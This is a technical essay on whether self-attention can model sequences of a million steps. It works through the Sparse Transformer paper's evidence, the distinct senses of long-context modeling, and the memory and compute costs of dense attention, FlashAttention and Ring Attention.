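# Long-context autoregressive generation: can self-attention model sequences of a million steps?

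## What it means to model a sequence of a million steps

An autoregressive model gives each element of a sequence a probability that depends on all the elements before it. To generate a sequence, it samples one element, appends it and repeats. Large language models work this way, as do many systems that produce speech, music and images. Most of them rely on self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Self-attention suits long sequences because a step can draw directly on a distant earlier step, without the information passing through every step in between. However, the computation it needs grows steeply with sequence length. In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant that needs less computation and argued that self-attention could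 in principle model sequences of a million steps or more.

Several commercial language models now accept a million steps of input. Whether this means self-attention can model sequences of that length depends on what "model" means, and people use the word for at least four different abilities.

### Predicting one step at a time

A step, or token, is one element of the sequence as the model receives it: a piece of a word, say, or a byte, or an audio sample. For a sequence x of n steps, the chain rule of probability gives

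$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This identity holds for any distribution. The approximation comes from using a single neural network to compute all n factors. For example, a model that treats "Maria lost her ring" as four steps might give "Maria" a probability of 1/256 as the opening word, then "lost" 1/32, "her" 1/4 and "ring" 1/8, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole sentence is the product, 1/262,144.

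The last factor in the probability of a million-step sequence is conditioned on 999,999 earlier steps, but the formula doesn't require a model to use them. A network that uses only the latest thousand steps still defines a valid probability distribution over million-step sequences, and one can sample from it indefinitely. The distribution will be worse wherever the distant past matters.

Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the log-probability of real data. The logarithm turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum, so each step adds a penalty for a poor prediction. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the whole procedure and notes that developers cut texts longer than the model's maximum length into chunks. The network then gets no training signal from connections between chunks. To generate a sequence, the same network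 outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, the surrounding program draws one entry, and the process repeats. The network can process all the steps of a known text in parallel during training, but generating a million steps takes a million draws, one after another.

With logarithms in base 2, the penalties are in bits. The four words about Maria have penalties of 8, 5, 2 and 3 bits, or 18 in total, and the sentence is 19 bytes long, so this imaginary model scores 0.95 bits per byte. *Parameter Golf* (2026) defines the measure as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of a corpus when a compressor uses the model's predictions. Lower is better, and a model that gave all 256 possible byte values equal probability would score 8. Researchers like the measure because it puts models that divide text differently on one scale, though imperfectly. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To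 Find Them* (2026) objects that the score still depends on how many tokens the text is split into and how many bits the model needs for each. The cleanest comparison here is to test one model on one text while varying how much of the past it can use.

### Self-attention on four steps

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, gives the standard formula:

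$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices convert the vector at each position in the sequence into a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys, each of length d, determine how much weight one position gives to the value it receives from another.

In the four-step example, the model must predict the next step from the last one, "ring". If d is 4, the query at "ring" might be (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys might be (2, 0, 0, 0) for "Maria", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "lost", (0, 0, 2, 0) for "her" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "ring". Multiplying the query with each key entry by entry and adding up the products gives scores of 4, 0, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to each of these numbers, which gives 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 12.11. The weights are about 0.61 for "Maria",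 0.08 for "lost", 0.22 for "her" and 0.08 for "ring". The output at "ring" is the average of the four value vectors with those weights, so information about Maria dominates it, which would help if the next words were "and she".

These numbers are invented; in a real model, training sets the matrices. Real models also run several such operations in parallel in each layer and stack many layers. They add a positional encoding, which marks each step's position, because the formula alone does not account for word order. They also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later step to minus infinity, so that "lost" can draw on "Maria" and itself but not on "ring". Without the mask, the network could copy the word it is supposed to predict during training.

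Self-attention can reach any step in its range, but its weights always sum to one, so a relevant step needs a larger score margin to get the same weight in a longer sequence. Suppose one earlier step is relevant and all the others score equally low. To get half the weight, the relevant step must outscore each of the others by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) in a sequence of four steps, and by 13.8 in a sequence of a million.

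Recomputing attention from scratch at each generation step would repeat most of this arithmetic. Computing the output at a fifth step requires the keys and values of all the earlier steps, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that only the current query enters the formula. Implementations therefore store the keys and values in a key-value cache and discard the queries. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then handles one new token at a time, adding its key and value to the cache and computing attention against everything stored so far, so the cache grows with every step.

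The context window is the largest number of steps, input and output together, that a model accepts. It is partly a commercial decision, because a provider's serving configuration can narrow the window below what the model itself would allow, as *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) notes. The output limit, the most that a model may generate in one response, is separate and much smaller. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for its current models and at most 128,000 tokens of output per request. OpenAI's *Compare models* gives 1,050,000 and 128,000. A single response can therefore make up at most about an eighth of a full window.

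### How much a million steps holds

The size of a step is a design choice. Phuong and Hutter's example sentence, "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", is 36 steps long if a step is a character and 7 if it is a word. Current language models mostly use word pieces, which are around four bytes each according to *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Child and colleagues worked mainly with raw bytes, and their longest sequence had 1,048,576 (2^20) bytes.

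| One step is | 1,048,576 steps hold |
|---|---|
| one audio sample, at 12,000 a second | 87 seconds of sound |
| one byte of a 64 × 64 colour image (12,288 bytes) | 85 images |
| one byte of a 1024 × 1024 colour image (3,145,728 bytes) | a third of one image |
| one byte of English text | roughly *Great Expectations* |
| one word piece of English text | roughly *War and Peace* plus *Great Expectations* |

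Each image size is the width times the height times three colour values per pixel. A model that produced the larger image row by row would run out of steps at row 341 of 1,024. Belcak and colleagues estimate 753,000 tokens for *War and Peace* and 245,000 for *Great Expectations*, at about 1.33 tokens a word. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens to eight average English novels or 50,000 lines of code.

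The demands of modeling a million steps depend on what each step represents. In raw audio at a modest 12,000 samples per second, a million steps might cover a theme and its first repetition, while a forty-minute symphony would need nearly 29 million. Learned codecs compress sound and images into much shorter sequences of codes, so a million codes cover far more material. In word pieces, a million steps is more fiction than most people read in a month, and a careful reader would expect names, promises and injuries to remain consistent throughout.

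### Four meanings of "can model"

The claim that a model can handle a million steps may mean any of these:

- (a) The computation runs. The network accepts the sequence, and training on such sequences is feasible on real hardware.
- (b) Distant context lowers prediction loss. The model predicts the next step better with the far past available than without it.
- (c) The model answers correctly about a long input.
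- (d) The model generates a long output with global coherence, meaning that distant parts agree in facts, plan, theme or structure.

The evidence suggests that a model can achieve one of these without being close to the next.

A model can run on long input and gain little from it. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) tested the Routing Transformer, a language model with sparse attention, by scrambling the distant part of its input. Shuffling the distant words slightly improved the model's perplexity, a measure of average prediction error per token. The distant text did help somewhat, mainly with words that the model could only have copied from there. The model had retained which words occurred but very little about how they fitted together. That model is old now, but models still accept more text than they can use well, and Anthropic warns its customers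 that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

Better prediction is weak evidence that a model can answer questions, because most predictions depend only on nearby text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the most recent text three open models needed to predict the next token in passages of up to 7,000 tokens. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The study counted only predictions that the models got right with some confidence, which probably favours easy tokens, and its passages were far shorter than a million tokens, so I would not assume the same percentage holds at that length. Most predictions will probably still be local, though, which means that average loss can hide a failure to recall distant details. If a million-token report gives a twenty-token serial number near the beginning and repeats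 it near the end, perfect recall might save 10 bits on each of those twenty tokens, or 0.0002 bits per token averaged over the whole report. Two models could therefore be indistinguishable on average loss even if only one of them could state the serial number.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models with long context windows and found that their perplexity did not match their performance on most of the tasks tested, which included question answering and summarization. Llama 2, whose context window had not been specially extended, had comparable perplexity.

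The largest step is from answering questions about a long input to generating a long output. Google reports about 99 percent accuracy when the model has to find a single fact in the input, and lower accuracy when it has to find several. Finding one fact takes one good match, but writing a novel is more demanding. Wan and Chen (2026) observe in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that characters, events and foreshadowing accumulate as the story grows, and each new passage has to stay compatible with all of them.

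Models have often failed to produce text of the requested length, well before coherence became the issue. *LongWriter* (2024) asked models with long context windows for articles of up to 10,000 words, and none got past about 2,000. The main cause was that the examples used to fine-tune the models had short outputs. Adding 6,000 long examples pushed the output beyond 10,000 words. Length is still unreliable in 2026. When Wan and Chen requested stories of 10,000 words in a single call, only 21 percent of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent by GPT-5.6 Luna came within a fifth of the target, though both models have room for far longer outputs. Researchers have also studied long output much less than long input. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, counted 104 papers on long context at leading conferences in 2024, and two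 of them were about long output.

A system can produce a long, consistent text without attending over a long sequence. Wan and Chen's system writes stories of up to 100,000 words chapter by chapter, from an outline and a running set of notes, and consults earlier chapters only through search and reading tools. Its stories are therefore little evidence of whether self-attention can keep a novel consistent, though this may well be the sensible way to write one.

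### Length without dependence

Not every long sequence needs global coherence. In a novel, a codebase or a symphony, a late part can be wrong because of an early one: a dead character speaks, a function call passes arguments that the definition 40,000 lines earlier does not take, or the finale brings back a theme that never appeared. A telephone directory can also run to a million steps, but almost everything that helps to predict the next entry is in the entry before it, so a model with a tiny context window would do nearly as well as one with an enormous window.

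*LongWanjuan* (2024) applies this distinction to training data, separating "holistic" long texts, such as books, papers and interviews, from "aggregated" ones, such as extensive lists, tables and short texts joined by topic. But genre is only a rough guide to long-range structure. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (2024) scored documents by how strongly their distant parts depend on each other. Academic papers tended to score high, but the storybooks it displayed looked much like short texts joined at random. These few examples show that a continuous book can have very little long-range structure, at least of the kind this score detects, but not that fiction in general lacks it.

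The choice of long documents affects what models learn. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, continued training a three-billion-parameter model on documents of at least 128,000 tokens. One version was trained on a random sample, and another only on documents in which more than 5 percent of the scored tokens became much easier to predict with long context. With the same training budget and sequence length, selecting documents this way raised the score on recall tasks at 128,000 tokens from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores for answering questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points.

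## The 2019 claim and the evidence behind it

Child and colleagues published their paper in April 2019, when transformers were hard to scale past a few thousand steps. In the abstract, they claim that their Sparse Transformers modeled sequences tens of thousands of steps long, and that self-attention could "in principle" model sequences of a million steps or more. Benchmark results for text and images support the first claim, but the second rests mainly on one row of a table about piano music.

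The main obstacle to longer sequences was memory. OpenAI's *Generative modeling with sparse transformers* (2019), the announcement of the paper, gives figures for a dense transformer with 64 layers and four attention heads (the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer). For two seconds of audio at 12,000 samples a second, the attention weights would fill 590 GB, while a typical deep learning processor had 12 to 32 GB. Discarding the weights and recomputing them when needed during training cuts this to 9.2 GB. This alone let Child and colleagues train dense networks on 16,384 steps, but memory use still grew with the square of the sequence length, so a million steps required another method.

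### Two ways to skip most of the past

Child and colleagues first examined what a dense network learns to attend to, using one with 128 layers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. Many early layers drew mostly on neighbouring pixels. Layers 19 and 20 split attention between a pixel's row and its column, and most layers in the second half gave weight to very few positions. If most weights are close to zero, a network might do as well without computing them. However, several layers drew on the whole image in ways that depended on its content, which a pattern chosen in advance can't reproduce.

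They proposed two patterns, each with a pair of heads. In the strided pattern, one head draws on the previous l steps and the other on every l-th step before the current one. With steps numbered from 0, the two heads at step i may use the sets

$$A_i^{(1)} = \{\max(0,\, i-l), \ldots, i\}, \qquad A_i^{(2)} = \{\, j \le i : (i-j) \bmod l = 0 \,\}$$

In a sequence of 16 steps with l = 4, step 14 can attend to steps 10 to 14 through the local head and to steps 2, 6, 10 and 14 through the strided head. Step 5 is in neither set, but step 6 can attend to it through its own local head. Information from step 5 can therefore reach step 6 in one layer and step 14 in the next. The same works for any pair of steps, because jumping back from the later step in multiples of l leads either to the earlier step or to a step fewer than l steps after it, whose local head covers the remaining distance.

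The fixed pattern divides the sequence into blocks of length l. One head draws on the current block, and the other on the last c positions of every block, which serve as summaries:

$$A_i^{(1)} = \{\, j \le i : \lfloor j/l \rfloor = \lfloor i/l \rfloor \,\}, \qquad A_i^{(2)} = \{\, j \le i : j \bmod l \ge l-c \,\}$$

With l = 4 and c = 1, the summary positions are 3, 7, 11 and 15. Step 7 collects information from step 5, and step 14 reads it from step 7. Every later block must get its information about steps 4 to 7 from that one position. Child and colleagues found that c = 1 significantly limited the network, and that 8, 16 or 32 summary positions worked well for blocks of 128 or 256 steps.

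A network can alternate the two heads from layer to layer, run them side by side, or merge them into one head that covers both sets. In each case, information can travel from any step to any later step in at most two layers.

### Where the saving comes from

At step i, the strided pattern uses about l connections for the local head and i/l for the strided head. Averaged over a sequence of n steps, that is

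$$l + \frac{n}{2l}$$

Increasing the stride l adds connections to the local head and removes them from the strided head. The average total per step is smallest at l = √(n/2) and only slightly larger at l = √n, where it equals 1.5√n. Multiplying by n steps gives 1.5n√n connections, which is of order n√n.

For n = 1,048,576 and l = 1,024, each step has 1,024 local connections and on average 512 strided ones, or about 1,500 in total. Dense attention averages about 524,000 per step, 341 times as many. Over the whole sequence, each head in each layer has 1.6 billion connections with strided attention and 550 billion with dense attention. Making a sequence four times as long multiplies the computation by 16 for dense attention and by 8 for strided attention.

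The fixed pattern saves less, because each block contributes c summary positions. With blocks of 1,024 positions and c = 32, each step would have about 17,000 connections on average.

### Text and images

The paper's benchmark results are for sequences of at most 12,288 bytes. On two of the three datasets, the sequences were short enough to train a dense network for comparison. Enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. The scores are in bits per byte.

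| Attention | Enwik8, 12,288 bytes | CIFAR-10, 3,072 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.00 | 2.82 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 2.85 |
| Strided | 1.13 | 2.80 |

The fixed pattern matched dense attention on text and took 42 percent of the time per training step. With 95 million parameters, the network equalled the score of Transformer-XL, which had 277 million. On CIFAR-10, the previous best score was 2.85. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, a strided network scored 3.44, compared with the previous best of 3.52.

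The sparse network's advantage over the dense one is surprising, since the dense network could learn to ignore the same connections. Child and colleagues suggested that either the sparse patterns suit the data or dense attention is harder to train. Later work on Enwik8 also found that most heads don't need a long range. In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) let each head learn how far back to reach, up to 8,192 steps, and scored 0.98. In a smaller network with a limit of 4,096, the five lowest layers all learned the shortest range available, while a few heads in higher layers reached back several thousand steps. In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) kept the number of parameters constant and gave only 4 of 24 layers a long range. When the other 20 could reach back 512 steps, the score improved from 0.985 to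 0.974.

The strided pattern did badly on text. Child and colleagues attribute this to the data's layout. In an image, a fixed distance back can land on a related pixel, but the byte 128 places back in an article has no particular relevance. This can't be the full explanation, because their ImageNet network also used a stride of 128, and each row of those images takes 192 bytes, so only every third jump lands in the same column. The strided pattern connects every pair of steps on Enwik8, just as it does on images, but it still did 0.13 bits per byte worse than dense attention, so a path between two steps evidently doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to use it.

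The paper has one test of whether distant text helps. Child and colleagues scored the trained Enwik8 network only on predictions that had at least a given amount of text before them. The loss fell steadily from 0.9952 with a minimum of 6,144 bytes to 0.9908 with a minimum of 12,160. They concluded that the network was using long-term dependencies.

The gain is small, about 54 bits over a full window of 12,288 bytes. This is partly because the test compares long contexts with slightly longer ones. Even at the lowest setting, the average prediction had about 9,200 bytes of context. The extra text may also have been of little use. Rae and Razavi put the average Enwik8 article at 8 kilobytes, so the far end of the window often lies in a different article. Half of the improvement came from the last increase in the minimum context, from 11,904 to 12,160 bytes, which lengthens the average context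 by only 128 bytes. This is odd, because if distant text were causing the improvement, one would expect the gains to shrink as the context grew.

### A million steps of piano music

Child and colleagues tested longer sequences on raw audio, using the 413 hours of solo piano recordings that Dieleman, van den Oord and Simonyan (2018) had assembled for *The challenge of realistic music generation*. They did not compare their results with other models because they lacked the details of how the earlier team had processed the recordings. Instead, they tested how large a strided network they could train at each sequence length if the whole model had to fit on a processor with 16 GB of memory.

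| Sequence length | Duration at 12,000 samples a second | Parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 5.5 seconds | 152 million | 1.97 |
| 262,144 | 22 seconds | 25 million | 2.17 |
| 1,048,576 | 87 seconds | 3 million | 2.99 |

The last row is the evidence for a million steps. The network ran, and it learned something, since 2.99 bits is well below the 8 bits that uniform guessing would give. But it predicted much worse than the network with the shortest context.

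Length and model size changed together. Child and colleagues estimated that a sequence four times as long required a model about eight times smaller, in line with computation that grows as n√n, and the model shrank by a factor of 50 from the first row to the last. The three rows don't show how much of the extra loss came from the smaller model and how much, if any, came from the greater length. A three-million-parameter network trained on 65,536 steps would have largely settled this, but the paper doesn't include one. If that network had scored worse than 2.99, the longer context would have been helping.

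The million-step network is a weaker model of long music than a crude alternative, which splits the million steps into 16 pieces and gives each to the 152-million-parameter network, with no memory between pieces. If that network's score of 1.97 holds for every piece, it would encode the 87 seconds in about 258 kilobytes, whereas the million-step network would need 392. At the million-step network's size, access to the whole 87 seconds helped far less than the parameters given up for it would have.

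Dieleman and colleagues had already run into this trade-off. To extend the range of WaveNet, a convolutional network for audio, to three seconds, they cut the width of its layers from 512 units to 192 so that it would fit in memory. Its output still sounded like a piano but was incoherent. In a blind test, 28 listeners rated it 1.71 out of 5 for musicality, compared with 2.43 for a full-width network with an eighth of the range. To get around this, they first compressed the audio into codes, which let them model about 400,000 samples, or 25 seconds.

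Longer context can still help in raw audio. In *It's Raw! Audio Generation with State-Space Models*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested one model at several context lengths, a comparison missing from the 2019 table. Their model carries a running summary of the past instead of using attention. They trained it on Beethoven sonatas with contexts from one second (16,000 steps) to eight (128,000), and reduced the number of clips in each batch so that every update covered the same amount of sound. After 200,000 updates, the loss was 1.364 bits per byte with the shortest context and 1.007 with the longest. The recordings and sampling rate differ from those of Child and colleagues, so the scores aren't comparable, but the improvement with longer context suggests that the Sparse Transformer's scores got worse because the models were smaller.

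Child and colleagues released samples only from the shortest setting, each about five seconds long. They wrote that these samples "clearly demonstrate global coherence" and vary in style from rhythmic to forceful playing. They also wrote that quality "quickly degrades" at greater lengths, which they attributed to the smaller models. The clips on OpenAI's page sound longer because each one joins several separate samples. No panel of listeners rated the samples. Five seconds is long enough for a musical phrase or two, but Dieleman and colleagues note that musical form typically spans several minutes. The evidence for images is of the same kind. Child and colleagues looked at 12,288-byte images from a 300-million-parameter network and saw long-range structure in most of them.

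### What "in principle" assumes

The paper doesn't spell out the argument for a million steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Any step can pass information to any later step within a fixed number of layers.
2. A network can learn to use these indirect routes about as well as direct connections.
3. Memory and computation for a million steps fit on real hardware.
4. The million-step network was poor because it was small, so a larger one at the same length would be good.

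The routes exist by construction. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, also proved that transformers with the strided or fixed pattern can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, as dense ones can. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) extends this to most sparse patterns that connect all the steps. But Yun and colleagues' theorem concerns patterns in which steps may also draw on later steps, and it assumes a fixed sequence length and allows any number of layers. For a million steps, even with one number per step and only two values to tell apart, their construction would need more than 2 to the power of 1,048,576 layers. The dense version of the proof needs about as many, so sparse attention is no worse in this respect, but neither proof shows what a network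 of 50 layers can learn.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks learn to use the routes. Yun and colleagues also trained small networks to copy a string of 127 symbols, which requires each step to fetch one symbol from 128 places back. With one layer, five of the six strided and fixed versions got about 1 percent right, and the other got 7 percent. With two layers the scores ranged from 56 to 100 percent, and with four they were all above 99. So networks do learn to relay information when the task requires it, at least over 256 steps.

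Language is harder. In *PowerAttention*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced dense attention in Qwen2-7B, an open language model, with several sparse patterns, including a version of the strided one, and briefly retrained it. After training on the task, the strided model could find a password hidden anywhere in 32,000 tokens, so information could travel through the sparse connections. But its perplexity on books stayed flat as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (10.01 and 10.03), while the dense model's fell from 9.77 to 9.42. On RULER, a set of 13 tasks that include retrieval, tracing variables and answering questions, the strided model averaged 45 at 32,000 tokens, against 79 for dense attention, even though it kept some dense layers for this test. This is a harsh test of the 2019 design, because the model had originally been trained with dense attention and Chen and colleagues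 removed up to 94 percent of the connections to imitate much longer inputs. Still, the result looks much like the strided pattern's result on Enwik8.

One possible reason is that information fades as it passes between steps. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives a mathematical argument for the simpler case in which every layer draws only on nearby steps. In theory, each layer extends the reach, but dilution and residual connections, which carry each step's own information past the attention operation, keep the effective range close to a single window. Information should fade less over two hops than over dozens, but the intermediate step still has to compress information about its neighbours into one vector before later steps determine what is needed.

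The hardware premise is the one that Child and colleagues demonstrated, with a network of three million parameters. The qualifier "in principle" matters most for the last premise, about size. That premise is plausible, since WaveNet suffered from thinning and Goel and colleagues' model gained from longer clips. But it was a prediction about networks that nobody had trained, and it assumes that the second premise, which held for the right pattern at 12,288 steps, would still hold at 85 times that length. OpenAI's announcement was more cautious than the abstract. It described the patterns as "only preliminary steps" and said that generating very high-resolution images or video one element at a time still seemed impractical.

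The paper therefore established sense (a), that the computation runs, at a million steps for a very small network. Its evidence for sense (b), that distant context improves prediction, is a gain of less than half a percent at about 12,000 steps. It did not test question answering, sense (c). Its evidence for sense (d), that the model's output is globally coherent, is what Child and colleagues saw and heard in samples of at most 65,536 steps, a sixteenth of the claimed length.

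## The cost of letting every step attend to every earlier step

Child and colleagues turned to sparse patterns because they could not run dense attention on a million steps. Others have since run it at that length without changing the formula, by reordering the arithmetic and spreading it over many processors. Dense attention still takes a lot of arithmetic when the model reads its input, a lot of memory to hold the keys and values, and a lot of time to move them to the processor whenever the model generates a token.

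### Reading the input

Dense attention over n steps involves about n²/2 pairs of steps. For n = 1,048,576, these are the 550 billion connections per head and layer counted earlier. Each pair takes four operations per unit of head width: a multiplication and an addition to compute the score, and another of each to add the weighted value to the output.

In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) count the operations for Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and 128 attention heads of width 128. For a million tokens, attention takes 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations and the rest of the network takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷. Attention grows with the square of the input length, while the rest grows in proportion to it, so the two would be equal at about 196,000 tokens. In a model this large, attention is a small part of the work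 for short inputs but five sixths of it at a million tokens.

On 128 Nvidia H100 processors, Llama 3 405B processed 128,000 tokens in 3.8 seconds and a million tokens in 77, so about eight times the input took about twenty times as long. The test measured only speed. The model supports at most 128,000 tokens, and there is no reason to expect sensible answers from it at a million.

### Storing the keys and values

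The size of the key-value cache, in bytes, is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head width} \times \text{bytes per number} \times n$$

where the 2 accounts for keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies this to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. With 2 bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes. At 1,048,576 tokens the cache is 344 GB, while the model's own weights take 140 GB and an H100 holds 80.

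That figure already includes an eightfold reduction in cache size. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values.

DeepSeek-V2 (2024) goes further with latent compression, storing a single vector of 576 numbers per layer in place of the full keys and values for all 128 heads. The third saving comes from lower precision, storing each number in 8 bits or fewer instead of 16. Qwen3.6-27B (2026) uses dense attention in only 16 of its 64 layers; the other 48 keep a running state of fixed size. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives that model's cache size at two precisions.

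| Design | Bytes per token | Cache at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B if no heads shared | 2,621,440 | 2.75 TB |
| Llama 3 70B, 8 shared heads | 327,680 | 344 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2, latent vectors | 69,120 | 72 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4 shared heads in 16 layers, 16-bit | 65,536 | 69 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the same in 8-bit | 32,768 | 34 GB |

Singh reports that quality falls faster below 4 bits of precision when the rounding scheme is simple. A few channels of the keys contain very large numbers, which dominate the rounding error. KVQuant handles these outliers separately and gets down to 3 bits with a perplexity increase of less than 0.1.

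*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that the caches of 15 recent designs range from 1.9 GiB to 305 GiB per million tokens. The smaller caches are mostly due to having fewer layers with full attention. In every design that keeps any such layers, doubling the number of tokens still doubles the cache.

### Generating one token at a time

To generate a token after a million others, Llama 3 70B must compare one new query per head with every stored key. This takes about 2.7 × 10¹² operations, twenty times as many as the rest of the network needs for that token. Eight H100s could do all this arithmetic in under 0.4 milliseconds. But they would also have to read the 344 GB cache and the 140 GB of weights, which takes 18 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth, so the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. According to Singh, an H100 can perform about 295 operations in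 the time it takes to read one byte, but attention with eight queries per key performs only 8 operations per byte. Users served at the same time can share each read of the weights, but each user's sequence has its own cache.

This makes generating a million tokens much slower than processing them as input, although the number of query-key pairs is the same. Over a million generated tokens, the cache would average half its final size, and the processors would read 180 petabytes from it. Reading both the cache and the weights would take eight H100s about 3.4 hours at full bandwidth. At their peak arithmetic speed, the same processors could process a million-token input in about 200 seconds.

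Attending to every earlier step adds little time per token at shorter contexts. When Yang and colleagues ran Llama 3 405B on a single host with eight H100s, each new token took 44.5 milliseconds after 8,000 tokens and 46.3 after 128,000, because reading the model's weights took most of the time. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) estimates that at a million tokens on a B200, a newer Nvidia processor, reading stored context dominates the time per token, even in designs that scan a small index to choose which steps to attend to. Adding machines helps much less with generation than with reading the input. When Yang and colleagues split the 128,000-token sequence over four hosts, the time per token rose from 46 to 71 milliseconds because the hosts had to exchange results for every token.

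### How exact attention reached a million steps

The matrix of attention weights for one head at this length has 1.1 × 10¹² entries, or 2.2 TB at 2 bytes each. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores it. As *AVO* (2026) describes, the algorithm goes through the keys in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, a running sum of exponentials, ℓ, and a running weighted sum of values, o. A new block with scores s_j and values v_j updates them as follows:

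$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, the output is o divided by ℓ.

In the earlier example, the query at "ring" had scores of 2, 0, 1 and 0 for "Maria", "lost", "her" and "ring". Suppose the algorithm takes "her" and "ring" first. The largest score is 1, and the sum is 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.37. The next block, "Maria" and "lost", contains a higher score, 2, so the algorithm multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹, which gives 0.50, and adds 1 + e⁻² = 1.14. The total is 1.64, and the weight of "Maria" is 1/1.64 = 0.61, as before. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the result, which is exact apart from rounding.

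FlashAttention uses less memory and moves less data, but it still computes attention for every pair of steps. Tomczak and Kuppannagari (2025), in *Longer Attention Span*, timed it for a single head on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. It took 3.5 seconds for 1.6 million steps, 372 seconds for 16 million and 37,477 seconds, more than ten hours, for 160 million. Each tenfold increase in length multiplied the time by slightly more than 100. With FlashAttention, the model must also still read the cache during generation (*KVSeal*, 2026).

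Newer versions mostly adapt the same algorithm to newer chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), matrix multiplication on Nvidia's Blackwell chips has become so fast that the exponentials in the softmax are a bottleneck, and FlashAttention-4 approximates them with polynomials. The version in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was on average 7.3 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, but 1.5 percent slower at the forward pass with a causal mask, which a language model runs to read a prompt.

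Even without storing the attention matrix, a network must store each layer's output for every step, and a long sequence can exceed one processor's memory. In *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023) divided the sequence among processors arranged in a ring. With four processors, each holds the queries, keys and values for a quarter of the sequence. Each processor computes attention between its queries and the keys it currently holds, while sending a copy of those keys and values to the next processor and receiving another block from the previous one. After three transfers, each processor has received every block of keys and values. It combines its partial results using the same rescaling as FlashAttention.

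The transfers need not add any time. For a block of c steps and vectors of width d, the computation takes 4dc² operations and the transfer 4cd bytes. As c grows, the computation grows faster than the transfer, so with large enough blocks the next keys arrive before the processor finishes with the current ones. This requires blocks of about 1,000 steps on A100s with fast links and about 24,500 over a slower network. On 32 A100s, Ring Attention let Liu and colleagues train a seven-billion-parameter model on sequences of up to 4 million tokens, compared with 128,000 before.

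The causal mask also makes the work uneven, because the host with the end of the sequence has far more pairs to compute than the host with the beginning. To balance the load, Yang and colleagues cut the sequence into twice as many chunks as there are hosts. The first host gets the first and last chunks, the second host gets the second and second-to-last, and so on.

Ring Attention, like FlashAttention, reorganizes the computation, but the amount of work still grows quadratically with sequence length. Yang and colleagues put the time to process a million tokens at about 1,200 seconds on a single host of eight H100s, or 9,600 processor-seconds. Their run on 128 processors used a similar amount, 9,856 processor-seconds.

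### The Large World Model

Ring Attention's length records showed what fits in memory but didn't test what a model learns. In *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a working model, the Large World Model, on million-token sequences. They started from Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,000-token window, and continued training it on books in five stages, increasing the sequence length from 32,768 tokens to 1,048,576. On the same hardware, they processed about 600 million tokens an hour in the first stage and 31 million in the last. The last stage used 1.8 billion tokens, which is only about 1,700 full-length sequences.

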